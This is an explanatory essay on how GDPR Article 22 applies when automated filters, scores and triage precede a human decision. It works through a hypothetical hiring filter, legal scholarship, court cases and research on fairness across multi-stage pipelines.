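# Where the decision is made when people and automated systems decide in stages

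## Decisions made in stages, and the law's rule on automated ones

Organisations make many decisions about people in stages. A bank buys a credit score before a clerk opens the loan file, and an employer runs applications through screening software before a recruiter reads any of them. A *multi-stage decision* is a process in which two or more steps, some automated and some human, together produce an outcome for a person. Usually a human acts last and signs the result, but an automated step may already have settled it. Whether it did matters legally in the European Union, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based on automated processing alone.

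A hypothetical employer has 1,000 applicants. Software filters all the applications and rejects 800. A recruiter sees the other 200, each with a machine score and a machine-written summary, and hires 50. The filter result, the score and the summary are *intermediate assessments*, which are automated outputs produced before the last step. The recruiter's review is the *human step*, when a person reviews, approves or changes the outcome.

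Nobody at the employer looked at the 800 applications that the filter rejected. Someone chose the software and set its criteria, but for all applicants at once, without weighing any single case. If the employer tells the public that its recruiters make every hiring decision, that is true of the hires but false of most of the rejections, since 800 of the 950 (84 per cent) came from the filter.

The 50 who got jobs had to pass both stages, and the recruiter could have rejected any of them. It is harder to say where the decision was made for the 150 whom the recruiter saw and rejected. The recruiter may have read each application closely and formed a view, or may have gone down the list in order of score until the posts ran out. The employer's files could look identical in both cases, with a name, a score and a signature.

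The *decision point* is the stage that settles the outcome, even if the organisation formally calls another stage the decision. *Foreclosure* happens when an earlier stage removes, or makes very unlikely, outcomes that the person deciding later could otherwise have chosen. One process can have different decision points for different people. For the 800 it is the filter, and for the 200 it is either the recruiter or something the recruiter merely followed.

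Foreclosure also comes in degrees. It is complete if the recruiter has no access to the rejected pile, and complete in practice if the recruiter can open the pile but never does. Foreclosure is harder to detect with scores. Suppose 100 of the 200 candidates have a low score and the recruiter hires two of them, compared with 48 of the 100 who have a high score. The low scores may have foreclosed those candidates, or the candidates may have been weaker and the recruiter would have passed them over anyway. Telling which happened requires knowing what the recruiter would have done without the scores.

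### What software does before a person acts

The employer's software does three jobs, and they work on the recruiter in different ways.

Sorting determines which cases reach a person, or what kind of attention they get. When software sends cases down different routes, this is usually called *triage*. The filter is a sorter because it keeps the 800 from reaching the recruiter, rather than influencing the recruiter's view of them.

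When a system scores applicants or makes recommendations, the recruiter still sees each case, with the system's verdict attached, and can still choose any option. An applicant who scores 31 out of 100 can still get the job if the recruiter is willing to go against the score and has grounds to do so.

A summary replaces what the recruiter would otherwise read, without judging applicants or removing any of them. If it leaves out a nursing qualification that appears in an applicant's five pages, the recruiter cannot give that qualification any weight. A recruiter can see a low score and distrust it, but has no reason to suspect that the summary is missing something.

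### The rule in Article 22

Legislators worried about such arrangements long before machine learning. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, trace the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to the French Data Protection Act of 1978, which prohibited automated decisions in judicial, administrative and private matters if they assessed human behaviour in a way that profiled the individual. The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. That article covered only processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person and had no exception for consent. Authorities seldom enforced it.

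Its successor is Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since 2018. The first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone. A process must meet three conditions for the right to apply: it must contain a decision, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and the effect must be serious enough.

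The GDPR does not define "decision". Lee Bygrave, a legal scholar whose account other writers often start from, describes making a decision about someone as adopting a particular attitude or stance towards that person. He distinguishes this from the stages that prepare or support the decision. On his account, the recruiter's yes or no is plainly a decision, while the score looks more like preparation.

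Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue for a wider reading of "decision" that includes recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for someone. They rely partly on recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles and guide their interpretation, which states that a decision "may include a measure". They also argue from the rule's purpose that it would be absurd to exempt a process because a human is involved, even where that person makes no practical difference. They acknowledge the objection that their reading makes the word "solely" redundant. If every automated output that leads to a result is itself a decision, adding a human step would never take a process outside the rule.

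That objection has force against treating the score as a decision, but much less against treating the filter as one. No human step followed for the 800, so the filter's output was a decision in the ordinary sense of the word. The employer's best reply would be that it made one decision, the choice of 50 people out of 1,000, and that a human made it. In their 2021 article *Is that your final decision?*, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale call the underlying difficulty "locating decisions", one of five complications they find in Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a version of this difficulty in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, on credit scores that one company produces and another uses.

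A decision also differs from the processing behind it. In Davis and Schwemer's example of a bank that blocks a transfer, the block is the decision, and the money-laundering monitoring that led to it is the processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission's page for the public, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, does not separate the two and describes automated *processing* as permitted only under the exceptions. Taken literally, that wording is broader than the article itself and could cover the recruiter's scores as well as the filter, if the scores significantly affect applicants.

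"Solely" concerns human involvement. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, holds that a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person reviews the case and takes other factors into account. An organisation cannot escape the rule by having an employee rubber-stamp outputs they lack the authority or competence to change. Authorities and courts apply their own tests to the wide range of cases between real review and rubber-stamping, and Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found several courts that accepted quite limited human involvement as enough.

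*Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, notes that even a simple if-then rule can produce an Article 22 decision, because the test is whether a human being is absent, not how complex the program is. The commentary also says that the decision must involve at least some evaluation of the person. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, however, see the lack of any profiling requirement as one of the differences between Article 22 and its 1995 predecessor. This disagreement makes no practical difference for most hiring filters, because ranking people by suitability evaluates them on either view. It could matter for a filter that only checks whether an applicant has uploaded a certificate.

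The last condition is that the decision's effect must be more than trivial. The EDPB's guidance puts most targeted online advertising below this threshold. Recital 71 gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" and "e-recruiting practices without any ..." as examples above it, so the employer can hardly argue that losing the chance of a job is too minor. But the second example does not settle the staged case, because the hiring process as a whole included human intervention when a recruiter chose the 50, while the decision on any one of the 800 included none.

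### Exceptions, safeguards and a pending reform

The second paragraph of Article 22 lists three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated decision with serious effects if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

None of these exceptions clearly covers the employer. There may be no law authorising the automated decision. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when applicants who refuse lose their chance of the job. The remaining exception, for contracts, applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". A recruiter could read 1,000 applications, but it would take weeks, and it is debatable whether saving that time makes automation necessary or merely convenient.

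If an organisation relies on contract or consent, the third paragraph requires it to provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. The fourth paragraph bars the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a substantial public interest grounded in law requires it. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case. Recital 71 also refers to an explanation of the decision, which Article 22 does not mention.

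Lawyers long disagreed over whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions outright or only gives people a right to object. The 1995 Directive had allowed either approach, and Belgium prohibited them by law while Sweden let individuals opt out. The difference matters a great deal to the 800, because under an opt-out the employer could run its filter until somebody complained, and an applicant who receives a standard rejection letter may never learn that there was a filter. The EDPB reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, and the Court of Justice took the same view in SCHUFA.

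The wording may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Mondaq's summary, it would allow an organisation to use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept that point and added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive. The change to the contract exception would remove the most obvious objection to the employer's filter, that a recruiter could have done the reading. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

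None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text can start only once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have one in February 2027. Until the two sides agree, Article 22 stands as adopted in 2016.

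### What turns on the answer

If the filter's rejection is a decision under Article 22, the employer needs one of the exceptions before it runs the filter. If it relies on contract or consent, any of the 800 applicants can argue their case, challenge the result and have a person review the application. The employer must prepare for these reviews, which take up some of the time the software saved.

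If the only decision is the recruiter's choice at the end, the employer needs no exception for the filter, and the 800 have no claim under Article 22 to a human reader.

The rest of the GDPR still protects them. The employer needs a lawful ground for processing their data, must treat them fairly, and must tell them what it does with the data. These duties can be enough to stop a system. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe cases in France and Sweden in which facial recognition at schools was found unlawful because it had no legal ground and was disproportionate, and no one had to decide whether Article 22 applied. The Dutch data protection authority found that a system for detecting benefit fraud breached the fairness principle because it used claimants' dual nationality. An applicant whom the filter rejected on similar grounds could make the same complaint.

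But these ordinary duties govern how the employer handles data, and none of them by itself obliges the employer to have somebody read the application again. They also constrain the patterns that a filter applies less than they constrain the handling of data. Hildebrandt (2022) notes in *The Disconnect Between 'Upstream' Automation and Legal Protection Against Automated Decision Making*, a review of Binns and Veale's article, that such patterns are often not personal data, since they describe a type of person and no one in particular. "Applicants with a two-year gap in employment tend to leave early" is one such pattern. It may be wrong about a given applicant even if the employer has handled that applicant's data correctly in every other respect, and the applicant then needs someone with the power to set the pattern aside. Article 22 provides for such a person, but only where the automated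 stage counts as the decision, so an employer has a reason to put a recruiter at the end of the process and call what the recruiter does the decision.

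## Five ways staged decisions complicate Article 22

Article 22 leaves open the questions that determine whether an employer can take its filter outside the article by putting a recruiter at the end. Binns and Veale set out five of these questions in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, using stylised examples based on real systems. Binns is a computer scientist at Oxford and worked on AI at the UK's data protection regulator from 2018 to 2020. Veale teaches in the law faculty at University College London.

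The idea appears earlier in *Explaining algorithms and automation*, slides that Binns prepared for lawyers in 2019. One slide reads "Upstream automation may fetter downstream discretion", and on another Binns asks where the decision is and who or what made it. "Fetter" is a term from English public law. An authority fetters its discretion when it binds itself so tightly to a rule that it stops considering exceptions. Binns applies the term to software, which can leave officials little to decide even when they formally keep their discretion.

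The article covers only the scope of Article 22, not its remedies. According to the abstract of a talk Binns gave on the work, published by Cambridge's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law (CIPIL 2020), the ambiguities would remain even if lawyers had complete definitions of "meaningful human input" and "significance". For example, however strictly a court defines meaningful review, the hypothetical employer's recruiter may give it to 200 applicants while the other 800 get none. The definition does not determine whether reviewing the 200 counts for the process as a whole.

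### People whom no one reviews

The first complication is *selective automation*, in which a process has human input overall but none in some people's cases. The 800 applicants the filter rejects are an example.

Selective automation can also favour the people it affects, because some systems automate only approvals. The EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who need no visa, ETIAS, checks each application against databases and risk profiles. Palmiotto (2024) explains in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that, under the ETIAS regulation, the system issues the authorisation automatically if these checks find nothing and passes the application to a national official if they find something. Norway's immigration directorate does much the same with family immigration and citizenship. Software grants the straightforward applications, and caseworkers handle the rest.

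A court could assess human involvement across the whole process or person by person. Recital 71 gives some support to the first approach, because its example is e-recruiting "practices" rather than single rejections. The text of Article 22 fits the second approach better, because its heading refers to "individual" decision-making and its first paragraph concerns effects on "him or her".

Suppose the recruiter spot-checks the filter by reading 40 of the 800 rejected applications, chosen at random, and reinstates two. If a court looks at the process as a whole, the check helps the employer argue that humans are involved. But nobody reads the other 760, and if the sample is representative, the filter wrongly rejected about 38 of them. At the extreme, this approach would let an employer exempt 999 unread applications from Article 22 by having someone read a single one. The person-by-person approach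 avoids that result, but it applies different rules to applicants in the same process.

British guidance on an earlier version of the rule supports the person-by-person approach. The ICO, where Binns had worked, advises in *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR* that meaningful human review should in most cases come after the automated decision and relate to the actual outcome, which a spot check of somebody else's file does not. The guidance no longer matches British law because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most solely automated decisions by default, subject to safeguards, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains. The guidance's reasoning is still relevant to the EU rule, which has the same structure as the British provision that the Act replaced.

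### Which step is the decision

Several steps in the employer's process could count as "the decision". Someone set the criteria, the filter applied them, software scored the remaining applicants, and the recruiter chose among them. Davis and Schwemer, who favour a broad reading of the word, point out that nothing in the text of Article 22 limits it to the last step. They also cite Bygrave for the possibility that an interim action within a longer process is a decision. Binns and Veale do not try to resolve the matter. Davis and Schwemer quote their remark that neither court rulings nor guidance from regulators offers an easy solution.

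The ICO's test is to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the legal or similarly significant effects. The filter clearly meets this test because it produces the 800 rejections. The test is harder to apply to the scores, because the answer depends on how far the recruiter relied on them, and the employer's files may not record that.

The automated step can also come last. Besides decision support and triage, Binns and Veale discuss systems that consolidate human decisions. Suppose four interviewers mark each candidate, and a program averages the marks and sends offers to the top scorers. The interviewers supplied all the judgement, but none of them chose who would get an offer. Under the ICO's guidance, people who merely supply the data for an automated decision are not meaningfully involved in it. An interviewer who has spent an hour with a candidate does more than supply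 data, but none of the four can change the result after the program has run.

In *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*, privacy professionals Kalev and Vranjanin argue that a person can make the decision before the software runs. Their example is a job advert that asks for three years' experience and a degree. The hiring manager has already decided not to consider anyone without them, they argue, so a tool that removes such applicants only executes the manager's decision and should fall outside Article 22. They limit the argument to simple criteria that anyone can trace, and accept that a tool that rates candidates or analyses their body language makes decisions.

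Their argument guards against absurd results, since without some such limit a webmail program that refuses a wrong password might be making an automated decision with legal effects. But the manager chose a rule without considering any particular applicant, and even simple rules need interpreting. Someone who worked full time for two years and half time for eighteen months has three and a half years' experience by the calendar, but two years and nine months in full-time terms. If the manager never thought about part-time work, the program's counting method determines whether that person gets through. Saxony's data protection commissioner took the stricter view in a 2019 activity report, treating automated filtering of job applicants as automated decision-making even where the criteria were set in advance. Kalev and Vranjanin think others should apply that position with caution.

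Courts can sometimes avoid ruling on whether an early step is itself an Article 22 decision. The Dutch government's SyRI system produced risk reports on people it flagged for possible welfare fraud, and several claimants, including the human rights organisation NJCM, argued that submitting such a report was an Article 22 decision. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that a report significantly affected the person, though it had no legal effect, but gave no opinion on whether the report met the definition of an automated decision. In SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice did answer the question for certain credit scores. *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA (C-634/21)* (De Cooman, 2024) lists the meaning of "decision" in multi-step profiling as one of four controversies among legal scholars.

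### Effects that could happen and effects that do

The third complication is whether Article 22's threshold of significance applies to the effects a step could have had or only to those it did have.

Suppose Maya and Jonas both apply to the employer. The filter checks their applications against the same criteria, rejects Maya, and passes Jonas on to the recruiter.

If possible effects count, Article 22 covers how the filter treated both Maya and Jonas. The filter could have rejected either of them, losing the chance of a job is serious enough, and no human took part. The employer must therefore meet one of the exceptions before it runs the filter on anyone, and Jonas has the same safeguards as Maya.

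If only realised effects count, whether Article 22 applies depends on what the filter's output did to each person. It ended Maya's application. It only sent Jonas's application to a recruiter, which is hard to describe as a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22 then covers Maya but not Jonas, although the same program processed both applications in the same way.

This second reading has odd consequences. If the filter used health data, Article 22's restriction on sensitive data would apply to Maya's rejection but not to Jonas's pass, and Jonas would have to rely on the GDPR's general rules for such data. The employer also has to find an exception and tell people about automated decisions before the filter runs, but it would not know until afterwards whom Article 22 covered. A cautious employer would therefore treat all 1,000 applicants as covered.

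The readings would still differ in what Jonas could claim afterwards. Suppose the filter misread his employment dates, let him through anyway, and passed the wrong dates on to the scoring software, which put him near the bottom of the 200. If the recruiter then turns him down, he has good reason to challenge what the filter did, but under the realised-effects reading, Article 22 gives him no way to do so.

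The wording of Article 22 does not settle the matter. It refers to a decision which "produces" legal effects or "significantly affects" the person, which suggests effects that actually occur. But the official EU guidelines say, in Palmiotto's summary, that a decision must have the *potential* to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices. "Potential" could refer to what this output may still do to Jonas, which is very little, or to what filters of this kind can do to applicants, which is a great deal. The second reading makes the rule very broad. A bank that screens 100,000 customers for fraud and automatically freezes one account would have made an Article 22 decision about every one of them.

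Article 22 may cover good effects as well as bad ones. Palmiotto reports that Binns and Veale compare the GDPR with the Law Enforcement Directive, the parallel EU law for police and criminal justice. The directive's rule on automated decisions refers to "adverse" legal effects, while Article 22 omits that word, so they conclude that it covers effects "regardless of their valence". The ICO's guidance likewise says that effects can be positive or negative. Jonas could then argue that the filter significantly affected him by raising his chance of a job from one in 20 to one in four. But a court might say that nothing significant happens to him until the recruiter decides, because the filter only improved his chances.

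If Article 22 counts favourable effects as well as adverse ones, but only once they occur, it could protect ETIAS travellers who don't need it more readily than those who do. An automatic travel authorisation has a legal effect, so Article 22 would cover travellers whom the system approves, although they have nothing to contest. Travellers whom the system flags go to an official, and the flag alone doesn't change their legal position. To be covered, they would have to show that the flag significantly affected them in some other way, as the claimants in the SyRI case did with the risk reports.

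Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, draws the line differently. Mike argues that mere non-selection in a single transaction falls below the threshold of significance, but that an assessment can cross it by changing a person's standing within a system and so affecting their access to later opportunities. The distinction suits platform work, which features in several of the cases Mike analyses. A courier who misses one order can take the next, but may keep missing orders if the app ranks them lower. The distinction suits hiring less well, because Maya loses her protection if her rejection is mere non-selection, even though recital 71 gives fully automated e-recruiting as an example of a significant effect. Her case would be stronger under Mike's test if the software company stored her low rating and used it again when she applied for another job.

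### A human who comes too late

Binns and Veale's fourth complication is foreclosure, where an early automated step closes off later outcomes despite human input. Suppose the employer's software books interviews for the 200 remaining candidates in order of score, and the recruiter makes offers along the way. Candidate 170 is excellent in an hour-long interview, and the recruiter has the authority to hire and would like to, but has already filled all 50 posts.

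Maya never reached a human. Candidate 170 did, but only after the order of interviews had settled the outcome. The employer can help Maya by having someone read her application. A second recruiter would not help candidate 170, who needed the employer to hold back its offers until the interviews were over, or to schedule the interviews in random order. Foreclosure, as in candidate 170's case, is also harder for an inspector to find, because the file contains interview notes and a refusal signed by a human. A count of unopened files would reveal that nobody opened Maya's.

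In his 2019 slides, Binns used visa processing to make a related point. An automated first stage may determine which officials assess a case, and so the type and quality of human judgement it receives, even if a human assesses every case. The UK Home Office used such a tool from 2015 to 2020. It sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor, and officials scrutinised those at the higher levels more closely. Palmiotto quotes the Home Office's defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Officials refused applicants of certain nationalities more often and took longer over their cases. Foreclosure would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove foreclosure, because officials might have refused those applicants more often even without the tool. No court ruled on the defence, because the Home Office agreed to stop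 using the tool before the legal challenge came to a hearing.

On a narrow reading, Article 22 does not apply to candidate 170, because a human with authority and competence considered the case and signed the refusal. On a broader reading, the review would not count as meaningful, because it could not have led to a different result. The ICO's guidance is closer to this reading, since it tells organisations to consider which options a system's design "creates or prevents". The booking order might also count as a decision in its own right. But the late interview slot had a serious effect only because the recruiter was making offers along the way, so we can't assess this reading without first settling the question about possible and realised effects. Hildebrandt, reviewing the article in *Jotwell*, also observes that the five complications are likely to be interrelated in practice.

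### Looking only at the last step

The last complication is that focusing on the final step can draw attention away from earlier ones, even if the person at the end could still choose any outcome. Hildebrandt calls this perhaps the most significant of the five, because the GDPR's focus on the final decision leaves out how earlier automated decisions affect its "choice architecture", or how options are presented to the person who chooses.

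Her example is software that infers how much someone is willing to pay. A person may use the inference in decisions about insurance, housing, credit or recruitment, and Article 22 does not apply because a human makes the final decision. An insurance agent who sees a suggested premium of €900 may be free to offer €600. But the customer does not know that the €900 came from a guess about how much they would pay, and the agent may not know it either.

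Kalev and Vranjanin, drawing on Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's survey of cases, report that courts and regulators mostly focus on the final stage when they decide whether a process is solely automated. This is understandable, because that stage usually has a date, a result and someone who can answer questions about it. But a regulator inspecting the employer could correctly find that the recruiter is well trained, has plenty of time for each file and often departs from the scores, and still miss 800 of the 950 rejections.

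Earlier steps can also do harm whatever the final decision is. Palmiotto describes a Home Office tool, in use since 2019, that sorts engaged couples into green and red categories to detect sham marriages. Officials could interview couples in the red category, visit their homes and delay the wedding by up to 70 days. Couples whom officials eventually cleared had still gone through the investigation. Palmiotto nevertheless concludes that such tools do not make decisions under Article 22, because an official decides whether to investigate and whether to impose a delay. She therefore looks beyond the idea of an automated decision and asks which fundamental rights each use of automation affects.

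Mike would keep such processes within Article 22 by adding their steps together. A series of automated steps could then trigger the rule if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit, services or public benefits is significant. Candidate 170 might have lost a few points for a gap in employment and then got a late interview because of the lower score. Neither step would look serious alone, but together they would have kept the candidate from getting the job. It is hard to know where to start counting. If one company supplied the score and another the booking software, it is also unclear whether the first company, the second or the employer made the cumulative decision.

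The Dutch court in the SyRI case did not rely on Article 22. It considered the significant effect of the risk reports when assessing whether the law behind the system violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. A claimant can make this kind of argument without identifying the decision, but it does not provide the specific safeguards in Article 22, such as human intervention.

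### Why the authors expect no simple rule

Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will find it difficult to reach "clear, fair and consistent interpretations" in many realistic contexts. According to its abstract, the 2020 talk would include some approaches to resolving the complications, but the abstract of the published article ends with this difficulty.

The employer's case supports them. A rule based only on the last step would be clear, but it would leave the 800 without protection. A rule based on what happened to each person would protect them, but the employer could not tell in advance whom it covered. Counting possible effects would treat Maya and Jonas consistently, but it would also cover the bank's 99,999 customers whose accounts nobody froze. These conflicts come from the staged process itself, so defining any single term in Article 22 better would not remove them.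 The conclusion still allows clear answers in particular contexts, such as the one the Court of Justice has since given for some credit scores.

Hildebrandt finds the argument convincing. Praise is expected in *Jotwell*, whose full title is *The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*, but she gives reasons for hers. Much writing on Article 22 is about whether it contains a right to an explanation. She considers that debate largely fruitless and credits Binns and Veale with avoiding it. She thinks the article's obscure wording, probably the result of legislative compromises, may undermine the "practical and effective" protection it is supposed to provide.

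She is more hopeful than the authors because she is thinking about new laws as well as the interpretation of the existing one. She thinks the article lays the groundwork for better rules on both automated decisions and decision support. She also draws from it a warning to legislators that AI laws covering only systems that learn from data will miss those that follow fixed rules. The employer's filter could be such a system, with a few lines of code that check for a degree and three years' experience, and it could still reject 800 people before the recruiter opened a file.

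## Filters and triage that settle cases before a person sees them

A filter needs an input, a threshold and a route for each result. The hypothetical employer's program might score each application form, giving points for a degree, each year of experience and each skill the advert names, and compare the total with a threshold of 60. Applications with 60 points or more go to the recruiter, who spends ten minutes on each. The rest go to a mail program, which sends a standard rejection a week later. The employer could have built other routes, such as sending near misses to a second reader.

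A threshold may reflect staff time more than suitability. If the recruiter can read 200 files, the employer can set the threshold so that 200 remain. The same application, scoring 63 points, could then pass in a quiet month and fail in a busy one.

Call the share of applicants who pass the filter *a*, and the share of those whom the recruiter then accepts *b*. The employer hires *ab* of all applicants and refuses 1 − *ab*. The filter alone refuses 1 − *a*, so the software's share of all refusals is:

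(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ab*)

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.25, the software's share of refusals is 0.8 / 0.95, or 84 per cent, although a person approved every hire. The recruiter's strictness makes little difference. If the recruiter hired none of the 200, the share would be 80 per cent, and it would rise towards 100 per cent as the recruiter hired more of them, because fewer refusals would come from a person. To lower the share, the employer has to let more applicants through the software. If 500 passed and the recruiter still hired 50, the software would account for 500 of the 950 refusals, or 53 per cent.

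### What a later stage can repair

The formula counts all refusals, whether or not they were correct. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable for the job and 70 of them pass the filter. The recruiter never sees the other 30, so can find at most 70 suitable candidates. A recruiter who recognises nine in ten suitable candidates finds 63, and perfect training would add only seven more.

The employer may never notice the loss. It has 50 posts, and 70 suitable candidates are enough to fill them.

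The ceiling can also be lower for some groups than for others. If the 100 suitable applicants are split equally between groups A and B, the filter might pass 40 from A and 30 from B. A recruiter who then picks 50 of these 70 without regard to group will hire about 29 from A and 21 from B, which preserves the disparity the filter created. To hire 25 from each group, the recruiter would have to hire 83 per cent of the suitable candidates who passed from B but only 63 per cent of those from A. Discrimination law may not allow this, and it would not help the 20 suitable people in B whom the filter rejected. If the filter had passed only 20 from B, the recruiter could not have hired 25 from that group.

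In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) worked out the general rule. They use a standard called equal opportunity, under which qualified people have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. They measure departures from it as the ratio between the groups' chances, and prove that the ratios from each stage multiply. In the example, suitable people in B are 0.75 times as likely as those in A to pass the filter. To achieve equal opportunity overall, the recruiter must therefore make suitable people in B who pass 1.33 times as likely to get a job as those in A who pass.

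This arithmetic describes averages, which can mislead when numbers are small. In one example from Bower and colleagues, 100 people apply, ten of them from a minority, and the company interviews 20 and hires two. Minority applicants have a third of the majority's chance of being interviewed, but those interviewed have three times the majority's chance of being hired. On average the minority gets its proportionate share of the jobs. But the expected number of minority interviewees is only 0.71, so in many rounds no minority applicant would reach the second stage. They conclude that a later stage cannot necessarily make up for an unfair first one.

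The rule also requires the first stage to be fair by the standard that matters at the last one. Suppose the filter passes every polished CV. In group A, 40 of the suitable people have one, but in group B only 30 do, because fewer had help with writing theirs. The filter treats the groups identically by its own criterion, and so does the recruiter, yet the gap of 40 to 30 remains. Two suppliers could each accurately certify their own stage as fair. *From Models to Systems* (2024) extends this line of work to recommender systems, where the selection step can pick items that don't match what users go on to choose.

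The result is worse for individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) show that two stages are enough to make the unfairness arbitrarily large, because a later stage may compare people with whoever else is left. In their example, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Two equally able people may have had the same chance of being hired, but the one who joins the stronger team is less likely to be promoted. They also show that naive audits miss such unfairness, and that whoever designs one stage must take some account of the other. Some of their designs still leave later stages flexible, so the employer need not fix the whole process in advance. *Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) addresses how to enforce fairness in an existing process while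 keeping the screening efficient.

Recent tests of recruitment software suggest a risk of unequal pass rates. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes audits in which researchers change a name or another demographic signal and keep the qualifications the same. Some audits found differences in hiring and salary recommendations. Others found that résumé screening reacted to signs of disability, or that small demographic changes altered rankings. A small change in score matters little if the recruiter reads every file, but it can decide the outcome if the software applies a cutoff. If the cutoff is 60, the recruiter never sees an applicant whose score drops from 61 to 59. These audits test how models respond, so they do not measure how many real applicants lose a job this way.

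### Errors that leave no record

An employer that wants to know how many suitable people its filter rejects faces the *selective labels* problem. A label is the outcome used to check a prediction, here whether a person did the job well. The employer gets labels only for the people it hires. If 45 of its 50 hires do well, it can report a success rate of 90 per cent whether 30 or 300 of the 800 rejected applicants would have done well.

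The employer therefore hears about bad hires, because managers complain about them, but not about bad rejections. This gives it reason to tighten the filter but not to loosen it. Retraining the software on the employer's records does not help, because they describe only people who got past the earlier version. If that version gave no credit for part-time work, the employer will have hired few people who relied on such experience, and its records will contain little evidence against the rule. The mistake can persist through every update unless the employer deliberately follows up a sample of the people it rejected.

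When software selects people for investigation, the cases it wrongly passes over stay hidden. Dent (2024), in *Automating public services*, reports that two-thirds of the claims flagged by a British system for finding housing benefit fraud were genuine. Officials could discover this by investigating the flagged claims, but they could not learn from those investigations how much fraud the system had missed.

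Human screeners can also settle cases before the final decision-maker sees them. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits the seven-stage hiring process of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Its analysts shortlisted candidates without documented criteria and kept no record of why they excluded anyone. Employers then chose candidates but returned no outcome data, so the agency could not check its shortlists against results. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, overall parity between men and women in such an audit could hide disparities by age and salary level. People over 55 were missing from the Barcelona process entirely, so no later stage could help them.

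### Software that only approves, only refuses or only sorts

Organisations can restrict which outcomes software may produce on its own. Schwarzmann (2024) reports in *The Computer Says So* that Canada's immigration department fully automates only positive decisions. The department bans tools that use predictive models to automate or recommend refusals. A senior official told her that a refusal must rest on an "objective, verifiable fact".

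Under an approve-only design, the software refuses no one, and everyone it does not approve goes to an officer. Its errors are wrong approvals, some of which are discovered later, when a visitor breaks the conditions of a visa. The people it does not approve still wait longer, and an officer who knows that the easy cases have been removed may be more suspicious of the rest.

The design also depends on approvals not being scarce. Granting one visitor a visa doesn't reduce the next applicant's chances. But if the employer let its software fill 30 of the 50 posts, the other 970 applicants would compete for the remaining 20, so the software would reduce their chances without refusing any of them.

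The employer's filter can reject applicants on its own, but only a person can hire them. This protects the employer against bad recruits but does not protect applicants against mistaken rejections. The arrangement makes most sense where a wrong approval would do much more harm than a wrong refusal, and where the refusal rests on a fact the applicant can check, such as the lack of a licence for a driving job.

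Software that only sets the order or depth of review does not itself refuse anyone. Canada uses one such tool to flag visa applications that match patterns from past fraud and send them to a specialist unit. The unit runs checks, and the deciding officer sees the results but not the flag. Schwarzmann doubts that hiding the flag removes the tool's influence, because the unit may look harder at flagged applications and so identify more of them as risky.

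Checking flagged files more closely can make a useless flag look accurate. Suppose 5 per cent of files contain a false document, whether or not they are flagged. If thorough checks on flagged files catch eight in ten of these and quick checks on the rest catch two in ten, officials will find false documents in 4 per cent of flagged files and 1 per cent of the others. They may then conclude that flagged applicants are four times as likely to cheat.

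Deeper review can harm even people who eventually get what they asked for. Dent describes British councils that dropped tools for checking benefit claims because the tools wrongly rated claimants as high risk and delayed their support. One council could not find out why the software rated people as it did, because the supplier treated the information as confidential.

Ranking cases has the effect of refusing some of them when nobody reaches the end of the queue. Suppose the employer abolishes its threshold and has the software rank all 1,000 applicants. The recruiter reads from the top and stops after 120 files, when the 50 posts are full. Nobody reads the other 880 applications, though the employer can truthfully say that its software rejects nobody. Those 880 people make up 93 per cent of the 950 who did not get a job, a larger share than under the filter. Nobody chose the cut-off at 120,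 and it would have been further down the list if the posts had filled more slowly.

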